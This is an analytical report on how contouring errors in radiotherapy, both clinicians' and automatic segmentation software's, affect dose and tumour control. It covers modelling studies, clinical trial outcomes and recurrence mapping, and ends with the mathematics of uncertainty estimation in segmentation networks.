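The oncologists rarely overlooked an invaded structure entirely. In the median patient, they identified between 89.5% and 100% of the structures the radiologist considered invaded. They mostly disagreed with the radiologist about how far the tumour extended within each structure, so their errors were more like a misplaced edge or a missing lobe than a missed node.

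The loss also varied widely between plans, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points, larger than the average loss. Since the plans' modelled chance of control started at about 88% and had little room to improve, this spread suggests that many plans lost little of it while some lost most of it.

The 17-point figure may be too high for two reasons. First, a single radiologist set the reference, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge could bias the result. Some of the "missed" tumour may be tissue that another radiologist would have left out. Second, Lu and colleagues cite a study of cancers of the hypopharynx, the lower throat, in which researchers compared outlines with tissue that surgeons had removed. The outlines included a median of 93% of the tumour, although only half of the outlined volume was tumour.

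Lu and colleagues also calculated the TCP over the reference tumour plus its 5 mm margin, so an underdosed strip of margin counted as underdosed tumour even where the tumour itself received the full dose.

### Why an earlier study found smaller losses

*Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* used the same formulas for 12 patients with the same type of cancer. It also calculated TCP over the tumour plus a margin, but found an average TCP loss of just over 1%. The four physicians' outlines were no better when measured by overlap. Under the physicians' plans, the share of the reference target that received the full 70 Gy fell by about 8% to 11% on average.

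Lu and colleagues suggest that differences in planning technique and model settings may explain the gap. The earlier study used a = −8, which reduces the effect of cold regions, but based on the table above, this appears to explain only part of the gap.

The dose just outside the target probably matters more. The earlier plans surrounded the 70 Gy target with a high-risk region at 60 Gy and a lower-risk region at 54 Gy. Lu and colleagues left out the intermediate region, so tumour beyond the margin could lie in the 54 Gy region. With their model settings, giving 9% of the target only 60 Gy lowers the TCP from 85% to 79%, while giving it 54 Gy lowers the TCP to 67%. The actual losses in the earlier study could be even smaller, because its coverage figure counts tissue at 69 Gy as uncovered.

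If this explanation is right, the same contouring error can be nearly harmless in one clinic and serious in another, depending on the dose each prescribes to the surrounding tissue.

Larger outlines can also expose healthy organs to more radiation. In the earlier study, plans based on the physicians' oversized outlines increased the dose to the optic nerves and the optic chiasm, where the nerves cross, by more than 50% on average. The modelled risk of damage to healthy organs rose with all four physicians' outlines.

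### A missed tumour inside a treated organ

A high dose to the surrounding tissue offers even more protection in the prostate, where radiotherapy usually treats the whole gland. Zhong, Lui and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical impact of contouring variability for prostate cancer tumor boost*, studied a technique that gives 77 Gy to the whole gland and up to 95 Gy to the tumour visible on MRI. If an oncologist misses the tumour, it does not get the extra dose but still receives roughly the dose planned for the rest of the gland.

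Zhong and colleagues drew on an experiment in which 45 radiation oncologists outlined prostate tumours. With conventional MRI, the median oncologist missed the tumour entirely in 13.6% of attempts. Adding a map from a more advanced type of MRI reduced the median to zero. The researchers then made automated treatment plans for 394 of the outlines, covering eight patients, and calculated the dose each plan would deliver to the tumour as outlined by experts.

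The researchers used a model from a randomised trial, rather than the EUD formula, to link tumour dose to biochemical failure within seven years. Biochemical failure is a rise in the blood marker prostate-specific antigen (PSA) that signals the cancer has returned. The predicted risk was on average 4.3 percentage points higher with the oncologists' outlines than with the experts' outlines. In 37% of plans the increase was at least 5 points, the threshold the researchers had set beforehand for a clinically meaningful difference.

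Across the eight patients, each gray lost from the coldest part of the tumour raised the predicted risk by roughly 1 to 1.5 points. This is less harm per gray than in the nasopharyngeal study, where Lu and colleagues' averages imply that TCP fell by about 3 points for each gray of EUD lost. The comparison is loose because the two studies summarise the dose differently, but it illustrates why no single conversion from missed volume to lost control can apply to every cancer.

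Predicted failure rates were about the same for trainees and practising oncologists, although trainees' outlines covered slightly more of the experts' tumour (51% against 46%). Some participants whose outlines fully enclosed the experts' outline achieved a higher tumour dose than the experts' own plan.

### How much error a margin can absorb

In a study of bladder cancer, a margin compensated for contour errors. *Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow* (Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 patients whose plans the clinic adapted to a new scan at each of 20 sessions. They received 40 Gy to the bladder and pelvic lymph nodes and an extra 15 Gy to the tumour or the scar where it had been.

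At each session, a neural network outlined the bladder and rectum. The software then used these outlines to fit the tumour outline from the original planning scan to that day's anatomy. Clinicians corrected the tumour outline in 68% of sessions. Azzarouali and colleagues reran all 340 sessions without corrections, made new plans from the resulting outlines, and checked how well those plans covered the corrected tumour outlines.

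The boost target was the tumour or scar plus 5 mm for microscopic spread, and a further 5 mm margin allowed for positioning errors. The unedited boost target was typically too small, with a median volume 78% of the corrected one and a median Dice score of 0.71. Yet the median share of the tumour or scar that received an adequate dose did not change. The median share receiving an adequate dose fell by 0.42 percentage points for the boost target and by 17 points for the boost target with its positioning margin.

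The contour errors used up much of the margin but, in the typical session, did not reach the tumour. The result also suggests how much Lu and colleagues' choice of target could affect their estimate, since the same plans can appear to lose almost nothing or a great deal depending on whether the calculation includes the margin.

Although the median change was small, coverage was too low in many sessions. The clinic required at least 98% of the boost target to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose. Unedited outlines met this requirement in 65% of sessions, and in the worst cases coverage was only about 70%. For the larger target of bladder and lymph nodes, they met it in 95% of sessions.

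The boost outline failed most often when the anatomy had changed. The share of sessions that missed the requirement was 17% when the bladder's volume was within 50 ml of its volume on the planning scan, and 54% when it differed by more than 150 ml. Azzarouali and colleagues assessed each session separately, so they did not measure how much dose a patient would have lost over the whole course. Shortfalls would partly even out only if they fell in different places on different days.

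Correcting the outlines adds about five minutes to a session, during which the bladder fills and its wall may move by about 3 mm. The margin has to be larger to cover this movement. Skipping the corrections would permit a smaller margin, but it would compensate for less of the contour error.

### Plans made from software outlines

Errors in organ outlines usually have little effect on the dose to the tumour. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* found that, for 25 patients with head and neck cancer, plans that used software outlines of the organs differed from the clinical plans by less than 1 Gy on average. The oncologists judged the target coverage acceptable in every one.

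The doses calculated for the organs also tend to be similar whether clinicians or software draw the outlines. Endo, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system*, replaced clinicians' outlines with software outlines for 120 patients across six parts of the body. The dose and volume measurements changed by no more than 5% in 88.1% of comparisons. But the researchers kept the original treatment plans, so they did not test how the dose would change if the planning software shaped it around the new outlines.

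Software outlines of a whole organ can also work well when that organ is the target, as in prostate brachytherapy, where doctors place radioactive sources inside the gland. *Deep learning auto‐contouring of target and organs‐at‐risk on post‐catheter implant CT images* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in target coverage between software and manual outlines, though this does not prove the two are equivalent. Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical outcomes for AI vs physician drawn contours after prostate brachytherapy comparable* suggests that such results may occur because outlines of different sizes all covered the clinically important part of the prostate. The Cleveland Clinic researchers consider their group of patients too small for definite conclusions and plan to expand it to 300.

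Automatically drawn targets can produce a few very poor plans among many good ones. In *Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy*, van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2026) used software to outline the breast and organs of 101 patients and plan their treatment, with no human edits. The software's targets closely matched the clinical ones, with a median Dice score of 0.95. The median tumour control probability (TCP) was slightly higher than for the plans the hospital had used.

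But 23 of the 101 automatic plans had a TCP below 95%, compared with 1% of the clinical plans. Those 23 plans pulled the automatic plans' average down to 82%, so their own average must have been below 40%. When the researchers replaced the software's target outline with the clinicians', kept the software's organ outlines and reran the automatic planning, no plan fell below 95%.

The target here was the whole breast rather than a visible tumour, so the missed tissue may have contained few cancer cells or none. Van Acht and colleagues caution that their TCP model assumes tumour cells are spread evenly throughout the breast. The very low values are therefore a more reliable sign that a plan seriously underdoses some tissue than of how many patients would relapse.

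Missed tumour can also distort the dose report for a visible tumour. *Dosimetric comparison of the BNCT treatment planning performances when using a nnU-NET* (2024) tested this in 16 cases of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, for a treatment that uses neutrons to release radiation from boron in the tumour. The lowest dose calculated for the network's outline was close to that for the oncologists' outline when the outlines overlapped well and had similar volumes. Otherwise, the network's outline tended to make the lowest dose look lower than it was. In the nasopharyngeal study, the oncologists' outlines had the opposite effect, making inadequate plans look adequate.

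## What patient outcomes show about missed or under-drawn targets

The losses of tumour control described so far come from models. They are hard to check in patients, because researchers cannot deliberately leave tumour untreated and a clinic that misses some by accident may never know. In 2017 Chang and colleagues found no study that had directly measured how differences in outlining affect patients' outcomes.

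Some researchers have compared how patients with good and bad treatment plans fared in past clinical trials where experts had checked the plans. Others have mapped where tumours returned after treatment or searched old scans for brain tumours that doctors had overlooked.

### Faulty plans in the TROG 02.02 trial

The best-known evidence comes from TROG 02.02, a trial in which 861 patients with advanced head and neck cancer had radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The review *Radiotherapy Quality Assurance for Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma* (2020) calls Peters and colleagues' 2010 analysis of the trial's treatment plans a landmark.

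A review centre checked the plans that hospitals submitted (687, according to HemOnc Today, 2010) and could recommend changes. After treatment, the committee running the trial reviewed all the plans and judged that 25% did not comply with the protocol. Hospitals had not changed any of these non-compliant plans on the review centre's advice. A second review found that 12% of all plans had faults likely to have seriously reduced tumour control.

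Peters and colleagues compared outcomes among patients who had received at least 60 Gy:

| After two years | Major faults in the plan (87 patients) | Compliant from the start (502 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 50% | 70% |
| No relapse at the tumour site or in the neck | 54% | 78% |

According to Chang and colleagues, incorrect outlines featured in only 24 of the 97 plans with major faults. The comparison of outcomes pools every kind of fault, so it gives no separate figure for incorrect outlines. If incorrect outlines did as much harm as the other faults, and the faults caused the whole 24-point gap, they would account for about six extra relapses in two years.

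The share could be larger today, partly because hospitals in TROG 02.02 used older techniques that shape the dose less closely, so more of the tissue around the target received a high dose. Outlining also causes a larger share of the faults in some recent trials. *Radiation Therapy in the German Hodgkin Study Group* reports that overly narrow targets accounted for 23 of about 27 major deviations in HD 17, a trial in Hodgkin lymphoma. Before a later head and neck trial, organisers asked hospitals to plan treatment for the same test patient. Expert reviewers rejected 13% of the 23 outlines of the visible tumour and 44% of the outlines of the clinical target volume (CTV), which adds suspected microscopic spread.

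### Separating the plan from the hospital

A bad radiotherapy plan is often a sign of an inexperienced hospital. In TROG 02.02, 29.8% of patients at hospitals that enrolled fewer than five patients had major faults in their plans, compared with 5.4% at hospitals that enrolled 20 or more. Inexperienced hospitals may also stage tumours less accurately, manage chemotherapy less well or respond more slowly to complications.

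These differences could be large enough to explain much of the gap. The 2020 review also describes a trial of 471 patients in which five-year survival was 51% at hospitals that enrolled few patients and 69% at those that enrolled many. That 18-point difference is close to the 20-point difference in TROG 02.02, although the two trials measured survival at different times.

The review also describes a study of 6,212 American patients. Among those who had intensity-modulated radiotherapy, the risk of death was 21% lower for every five more patients their doctor treated per year. Conventional radiotherapy showed no such pattern, which suggests that experience matters more when the technique is demanding. But part of the benefit came from fewer deaths from pneumonia caused by inhaling food or saliva, which has little to do with missing a tumour.

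The patients in TROG 02.02 whose hospitals corrected their plans provide a partial test of whether the faults alone caused the worse outcomes. If so, these patients should have done as well as those whose plans were compliant from the start. But the 2020 review notes an unexplained drop in survival after three years in a group that combined them with patients whose plans had minor deviations, so some of their disadvantage may have come from something other than the plan.

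Tumour stage is a less likely explanation in this trial, because major faults were about as common at every stage. But larger tumours were associated with worse treatment in *Implementing treatment according to the guidelines is of paramount importance*, which studied 112 women with cervical cancer. The 26 whose treatment deviated substantially from guidelines were on average almost seven years older than the rest, and their tumours were larger, at an average of 6.3 cm across compared with 5.4 cm. Large tumours are harder to cure even with a perfect plan, so a simple comparison of the two groups would exaggerate the harm done by the deviations.

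### Nine relapses in TROG 12.01

All 182 patients in the TROG 12.01 trial had intensity-modulated radiotherapy for cancers of the middle throat caused by human papillomavirus, which usually respond well to treatment. Only nine relapsed at the tumour site or in the neck. In *Radiotherapy quality assurance in the TROG 12.01 randomised trial*, Corry, Moore and colleagues (2024) re-examined the plans of all nine.

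One reviewer, June Corry, examined the plans without knowing the hospital, the oncologist or where the tumour had returned. Four of the nine plans had major violations of the protocol, which required at least 10 mm between the visible tumour and the edge of the high-dose target. After learning where each relapse had occurred, Corry judged that all four violations had probably contributed to the relapse.

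| Fault in the plan | Where the tumour returned | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Lymph node outlined wrongly, which also made the high-dose target wrong | Neck | Surgery impossible; died |
| Lymph node outlined too small; margin around the main tumour only 7 mm | Main tumour site and neck | Died |
| Margin around a lymph node only 4 to 6 mm | Neck | Surgery; alive with no sign of cancer |
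| Main tumour outlined too small, with a narrow margin | Main tumour site | Surgery; alive with no sign of cancer |

Three of the four cases involve the outline of visible tumour. The fourth is a margin error, which would have left the same gap even if the outline had been perfect.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of hospitals, because it links a particular fault to a relapse in the same part of the same patient. But the reviewer knew that all nine patients had relapsed, so may have looked harder for faults. Nobody did the same review for a matched group of patients who stayed well, so we do not know how often equally tight outlines did no harm.

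The trial's own checks provide a rough comparison. A panel of specialists reviewed the plans of 65 patients, before or after treatment, and nine of those patients (14%) had major violations that nobody corrected. Half of these violations were high doses to the jaw or to the nerves that serve the arm, and only two were badly drawn targets. Faults in the target were therefore much more common among the nine patients who relapsed. However, the panel and Corry may have applied different standards, since the panel had found no major violation in the plan of the first patient in the table.

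Corry and colleagues were most concerned that eight of the nine patients had not had their plans reviewed before treatment. But only 27 of the 182 patients had such a review, so by chance alone we would expect seven or eight of any nine patients not to have had one.

They also calculate that correcting the four plans could have reduced relapses from nine to five. This best case assumes that none of the four tumours would have returned after a correct plan.

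### An unexpected result in RTOG 0522

A larger American trial, RTOG 0522, is harder to interpret. Zhong, Men and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Clinical Trial Quality Assurance on Outcome*, analysed 767 of its patients, who had advanced head and neck cancer. Reviewers had judged that the target outlines followed the protocol in 411, departed from it acceptably in 310 and were unacceptable in 46.

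Control of the tumour at its original site differed between the first two groups (p = 0.004), but the 46 patients with unacceptable outlines did not differ significantly from either group. If bad outlines cause relapses, these patients should have done worst. Zhong and colleagues consider the result unreasonable and attribute it to the small number of patients.

The scores may also be unreliable. The protocol described a correct outline but did not define in advance what made a deviation acceptable or unacceptable, so the scores depended on the reviewer's judgement. They also varied with the site of the tumour, which can affect the chance of relapse however good the outline is. The researchers made 27 comparisons (three scores, between three pairs of groups, for three outcomes), so one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

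Patients with unacceptable dose coverage differed significantly in local control from both other groups. But the score measures coverage only of the target as drawn, so it cannot detect a lymph node left out of the outline.

Adding the quality scores to a model that predicted local relapse from age, stage and similar information barely improved its predictions. The model's c-index rose from 0.622 to 0.632. The c-index is the share of pairs of patients in which the model correctly ranks who will relapse first, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores did not improve predictions of survival or of the cancer's spread to other parts of the body.

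### Results pooled across trials

A 2013 meta-analysis by Ohri and colleagues, summarised in *Quality of radiotherapy reporting in randomized controlled trials of prostate cancer*, found that patients whose treatment deviated from the protocol had a 74% higher risk of death. Pooling trials increased the number of patients but also mixed more kinds of deviation. The share of patients with deviations ranged from 8% to 71% between studies, so definitions of a deviation probably differed widely.

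Another review, *Does quality of radiation therapy predict outcomes of multicenter cooperative group trials?*, gathered 17 studies from 1980 to 2012. In four of its head and neck trials, patients with inadequate radiotherapy had worse outcomes. The groups compared in such trials can be small. In one trial listed in the 2020 review, two of the four patients whose target was severely underdosed relapsed, compared with three of 49 patients without such a fault.

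Studies of medulloblastoma, a brain tumour that mainly affects children, come closer to isolating the effect of the target outline. *Inter-clinician delineation variation for a new highly-conformal flank target volume* cites a study of 174 patients in which those with a greater number of major deviations in the target volume were more likely to relapse. If these errors cause relapses, we would expect the risk to rise with their number, but a hospital that makes several errors in one plan may also be weaker in other respects. However, according to *Types of deviation and review criteria in pretreatment central quality control*, earlier reports on the same disease mostly described deviations that were minor or seemed to have no significant effect on survival.

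ARTFORCE, a recent head and neck trial, tested a treatment that gave extra dose to the parts of the tumour most active on PET and adapted the plan during the course. *Protocol compliance in a multicentric phase III trial* (de Leeuw, Giralt and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant link between deviations from this experimental treatment and relapse at the tumour site or in the neck (p = 0.15). The trial had only 221 patients, with fewer in the experimental group, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. A hospital could also deviate from the experimental treatment without leaving out any tumour.

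### Where tumours return

If missed tumour caused most relapses, tumours would usually return outside the region that received the full dose. To test this, researchers align the scan that shows the recurrence with the original planning scan, outline the recurrence and look up the dose planned for that tissue. Under a common rule, a recurrence is in-field if more than 95% of its volume lies where the plan delivered at least 95% of the prescribed dose. It is marginal if 20% to 95% of its volume lies there, and out-of-field if less than 20% does.

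Most head and neck recurrences are in-field. Almarzouki, Niazi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Failure Rate in Oropharyngeal Carcinoma Patients Treated with Intensity-modulated Radiotherapy*, studied 272 patients at a Montreal hospital that gave the highest dose only to the visible tumour and 3 mm around it. Of the 16 recurrences at the original tumour site, 14 were in-field, one was marginal and one was out-of-field. Such a small margin leaves little room for error, so harm from tight outlines should have been more likely to appear in these patients than in those treated with wider margins.

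Almarzouki and colleagues conclude that these tumours probably resisted the radiation. A surrounding region treated to 60 Gy may also have protected patients from small outlining errors, as it may have in the nasopharyngeal plans described earlier. The researchers had no scan for 30% of the patients with local recurrences and relied on clinical notes and radiology reports for them. But the pattern is consistent across the nine series they list, including their own, in which about nine in ten of about 300 recurrences were in-field.

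This is good evidence that missed tumour causes only a minority of relapses in these cancers, but missing tumour could still greatly raise a patient's risk of relapse. Suppose that oncologists miss some tumour in 10 of 200 patients and that 5 of those 10 relapse because of it, while 19 (10%) of the other 190 relapse because their tumours resist radiation. Of the 24 relapses, 19 (79%) would be in-field, even though missing tumour had raised a patient's risk from 10% to 50%.

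When radiotherapy follows surgery, there is no visible tumour to outline, and more recurrences fall outside the high-dose region. *Patterns of locoregional failure following post-operative intensity-modulated radiotherapy to oral cavity cancer* (Mohamed, Wong and colleagues, 2017) maps recurrences in 54 patients with mouth cancer. The recurrence was well inside the high-dose region in 30 patients, well inside a lower-dose region in ten, and started outside every target in nine.

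Some of the nine relapses arose from decisions about what to treat. Two patients relapsed in a parotid gland that the plan had spared, and three on the opposite side of the head or neck, which had received no radiotherapy. The oncologists had judged these areas unlikely to contain cancer. Such a decision differs from overlooking a tumour visible on the scan, although the tissue goes untreated in both cases.

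A high-dose recurrence can also result from a deliberate compromise. *Outcomes and recurrence pattern analysis of intensity modulated chemoradiotherapy in nasopharyngeal cancer* classed five of eight recurrences as high-dose failures. In two of them, part of the target received too little dose because it lay close to the optic nerves and related structures, so a better outline would not have helped these patients. Another of the eight recurrences was in a lymph node in the parotid gland, outside every target.

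The target itself can be poorly designed for the disease. Xiao, Li and Xu (2026), in *Mapping local recurrence after radical resection of pancreatic body and tail cancer*, marked 59 recurrences from 41 patients on one template scan and drew the CTV that guidelines recommend. It did not cover 24 of them. The guideline was written for cancers in the head of the pancreas, not the body or tail. None of the patients had received radiotherapy after surgery, so the map shows where cancer recurs without it, but not how many of the 35 covered recurrences it would have prevented.

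### Why the classification is uncertain

The share of recurrences that count as in-field depends heavily on how they are classified. *Assessment and topographic characterization of locoregional recurrences in head and neck tumours* (Ferreira, Marques and colleagues, 2015) classified the same 28 recurrences in three ways.

| Method | In-field | Marginal | Out-of-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the CTV | 2 | 18 | 8 |
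| Overlap with the region that received at least 95% of the prescribed dose | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Position of the recurrence's centre | 14 | 5 | 9 |

All three methods gave the same result for the eight recurrences furthest from the targets. They gave different results for most of the closer recurrences, which are the ones that could reveal an outline drawn too tightly.

One reason is that a recurrence may grow for months before anyone finds it. Suppose a few surviving cells lie 5 mm inside the edge of the high-dose region and grow evenly in all directions. When the recurrence is 10 mm across, it lies entirely inside the region and counts as in-field. By the time it is 20 mm across, about 16% of it has crossed the edge and it counts as marginal, although it began in tissue that received the full dose. *Combined Spatial and Dosimetric Recurrence Pattern Analysis* warns that classifying recurrences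 by their overlap with the high-dose region often makes them look marginal for this reason, especially those diagnosed late.

Using the centre of the recurrence avoids this problem if the tumour grows evenly, but if it grows along a nerve or against a bone, its centre may lie far from where it started. Weight loss and shrinking tissue also change the patient's anatomy between the two scans, so software has to stretch one image to fit the other. Ferreira and colleagues allowed 3 mm for errors in outlining and alignment.

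Studies also define the labels differently. In *Impact of LKB1 status on radiation outcome*, a lung cancer study, a marginal recurrence has its centre outside the planning target volume (PTV) but lies within 1 cm of it. Pisani, Vigna and colleagues (2021), in *Correlation of [18F] FDG-PET/CT with dosimetry data*, instead classed recurrences by the dose they received, with five of ten in-field, four marginal and one out-of-field. Even the out-of-field recurrence had received at least about 47 Gy, two thirds of the prescribed 70 Gy, in 95% of its volume.

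An in-field recurrence does not prove that the original outline was right. If an oncologist leaves out a strip of tumour but the margin covers it, the strip gets the full dose and any recurrence there counts as in-field. The maps also use the planned dose, and a patient who lay a few millimetres out of place at every session may have received less.

In Pisani and colleagues' study, an algorithm outlined the active tumour on PET scans from before treatment and again at recurrence. Four of the ten recurrences lay mostly outside the algorithm's original outline, with an overlap of 1% to 33%. The oncologists had used CT, MRI and physical examination as well as PET to draw the targets, and their outlines were larger than the algorithm's in all of these patients. Pisani and colleagues advise against using PET alone to define the target.

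### Overlooked brain metastases and lymph nodes

Brain metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere, show most directly what happens when a lesion is missed. In stereotactic radiosurgery, doctors give a high dose of radiation to each metastasis they have outlined and as little as possible to the rest of the brain. A missed metastasis therefore gets almost no dose unless it lies next to a treated one.

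Fairchild, Salama and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and imaging characteristics of difficult to detect retrospectively identified brain metastases*, studied patients who needed radiosurgery again within six months. They checked the MRI scans used to plan the first treatment for signs of the metastases treated later. Any lesion they found in the same place had gone untreated and had since developed into a metastasis that needed radiosurgery.

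The study includes, by design, only patients who came back for more treatment. It leaves out overlooked metastases that drugs controlled, and patients who died or became too ill for a second treatment. We therefore cannot use it to estimate what share of overlooked metastases become dangerous, or to determine whether finding them earlier would have helped patients live longer.

Treated metastases rarely grow back at the same site. In *A Comparison of Single Fraction and Multi Fraction Radiosurgery*, 38 of 681 did so during follow-up. We would expect this contrast with untreated metastases if leaving them out of treatment causes harm, but the two studies selected their patients differently, so we cannot use their figures to estimate the size of the effect.

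The list of a patient's metastases at referral is often incomplete. *Implications of Identifying Additional Cerebral Metastases during Gamma Knife Radiosurgery* (Patel, Ozturk and colleagues, 2011) compared the referral scans of 133 patients with new scans taken for treatment. The new scans showed additional metastases in 41% of patients, more often in those who already had several or whose cancer was progressing elsewhere. Some had probably grown between the two scans, and others may have been too small to see on the first. Because doctors found these additional metastases before treatment, the patients' survival cannot show what happens when metastases are missed.

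A metastasis can also grow beyond its outline before treatment. In the study of 681 metastases, one-year local control was 93.8% for those treated within ten days of the planning MRI and 61.0% for those treated later. Tumour growth during the wait would explain this difference. But the researchers chose the ten-day limit because it best separated good from bad results in their data, which tends to exaggerate a difference. Patients who waited longer may also have been sicker.

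MRI scanners distort images slightly, especially towards the edges, which can put the tumour outline in the wrong place. Software can correct much of this distortion. *MRI distortion correction is associated with improved local control in stereotactic radiotherapy* compared 220 metastases planned on corrected images with 199 planned on uncorrected ones, and found better local control with the correction. This fits the idea that a small shift can leave part of a metastasis outside the beam, though the study was not randomised.

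Software sometimes finds metastases that people have overlooked. *Automated brain metastases segmentation* examined the spots a program had marked that did not match a treated metastasis. Of these apparent false positives, 9% were real metastases that radiologists had missed and later scans revealed. Another 54% were metastases that doctors had deliberately left out of the target, mainly because the patient was having whole-brain radiotherapy. In *A Deep Learning-Based Computer Aided Detection (CAD) System*, Fairchild, Salama and colleagues (2023) trained a network on metastases that doctors had missed in routine care.

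There is much less evidence on lymph nodes. No study appears to have followed a group of patients whose oncologists left visibly affected nodes out of the target. There are only individual cases, such as the two patients in TROG 12.01 whose nodes were badly outlined. Both died after the cancer returned in the neck, but two patients are too few to give a rate. Also, when the outline is too small, part of the node still receives a high dose. Our patient's node was left out entirely, so it could receive much less.

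### Misses caused by software

No published outcome study or incident report appears to trace a patient's relapse to tumour that automatic contouring left out. This is weak evidence that the software is safe, because clinicians use it less often for targets than for healthy organs and correct many of its outlines before treatment. A relapse may also appear years later, and tracing it to the software would require the original automatic outline, the clinician's edited version and a scan showing where the tumour returned.

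The closest evidence comes from simulated errors that involved no patients. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* recreated typical failures in treatments that staff adapt to the day's anatomy, including an error in outlining the target, and measured how each one changed the dose. For the target error, it advised looking for unintended high doses outside the planned region, which endanger healthy organs but do not indicate missed tumour.

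## How a segmentation network's uncertainty is computed

An automatic outline shows where the software has put the edge of the tumour, but not how uncertain that position is. Most methods for calculating this uncertainty produce more than one segmentation of the same scan and measure how much they differ.

### The probability a network already gives

For each voxel, a segmentation network first calculates a raw score for every possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

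$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}$$

Here aₖ is the score for label k, and T, the temperature, is 1 in an ordinary network. If the score for tumour is 4 points higher than the score for healthy tissue, the tumour probability is 0.98. A probability near 0.5 indicates high uncertainty. This measure requires no extra computation, because the network already calculates it to make the mask.

Softmax probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* (Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common correction called temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues published in 2017. It divides the network's raw scores by a number T before the softmax. Without retraining the network, developers choose the T that makes its probabilities match the observed frequencies on a separate set of labelled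 scans. With two classes and T = 2, a probability of 0.98 falls to 0.875, and one of 0.02 rises to 0.125.

With only two labels, temperature scaling never changes the mask at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing both scores by the same number does not change which is larger. At a threshold of 0.1, this correction would bring every voxel that started with a tumour probability of 0.02 into the mask, whether it is tumour or healthy tissue.

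### Several answers for one scan

Equally well-trained networks may outline the same image differently, but one network's output does not reveal this variation. Monte Carlo dropout approximates it using a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that leaving it on and running the same image through the network repeatedly approximates sampling from the networks that the training data would support. The software averages the probabilities at each voxel to make the mask and uses their spread as the uncertainty.

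Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network, but it takes longer to run. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) used 30 runs per image and applied dropout only immediately before the network's final layer. The earlier layers therefore produce the same output in all 30 runs, so if they miss a lymph node, switching off units at the end is unlikely to reveal it.

The runs can also be very similar. In *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026), the standard deviation of the Dice score across 30 runs was less than 0.006 on a set of brain tumour scans. The paper interprets this as a sign of stable segmentation, but the scores would be just as stable if every run made the same mistake. Critics cited by Valiuddin and colleagues object that the spread between runs depends on the dropout rate and the size of the network rather than on the data.

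A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in the same period, is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each network processes the scan once. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* (Ziaee and Ovens, 2026) reports that ensembles often give good uncertainty estimates. However, five networks need about five times as much training, storage and running time as one. Developers can reduce these requirements by saving one network at several stages of its training, or by giving a shared encoder several decoders.

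Some researchers combine ensembles with dropout. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, trained five networks to outline throat tumours on PET and CT scans. They compared a plain ensemble, which needs five runs per patient, with one that ran each network 60 times with dropout, for a total of 300 runs. The two estimated uncertainty about equally well.

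Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several altered copies of a scan, which may be flipped, rotated or given added noise. The software then reverses any flip or rotation in the output masks so that they line up. The method works with any trained network without further training, but running time grows with the number of copies.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in multi-parametric MRI-based meningioma radiotherapy target segmentation*, used a more elaborate version of this idea. They projected each MRI slice onto a sphere from 121 different centres, each magnifying a different part of the image, and trained a U-Net on the projections. Their uncertainty measure counts how often each distinct output value occurs among the 121 predictions for a pixel. If all 121 outputs were exactly 0.5, the measure would be zero, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain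 value a single prediction can have.

### Measuring doubt and disagreement

Entropy measures how undecided a probability is. For a voxel with tumour probability p, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. For an ensemble of M networks with outputs p₁ to p_M and mean p̄, researchers calculate three quantities:

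$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty of the networks' averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Subtracting expected entropy from predictive entropy gives the mutual information between the voxel's label and the network's weights. It measures how much the networks disagree. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that mutual information is zero when knowing one of two quantities would reveal nothing about the other.

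The table shows these quantities, in bits, for four sets of outputs from five networks at a single voxel.

| Outputs of the five networks | Mean | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

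The first two voxels have the same mean and predictive entropy. In the first, four of the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, whereas in the second, all five predictions are uncertain between tumour and healthy tissue.

Suppose the third voxel lies in a brain metastasis. All five networks give it a probability of 0.02, so the ensemble leaves it out of the mask. Predictive entropy is low and mutual information is zero, so neither flags the miss. Healthy voxels elsewhere in the brain can produce the same five numbers, so no formula based on those numbers alone can distinguish the metastasis from healthy tissue. The networks can all make this mistake when they were trained on the same scans, and those scans contained few metastases of that kind or had labels that omitted them.

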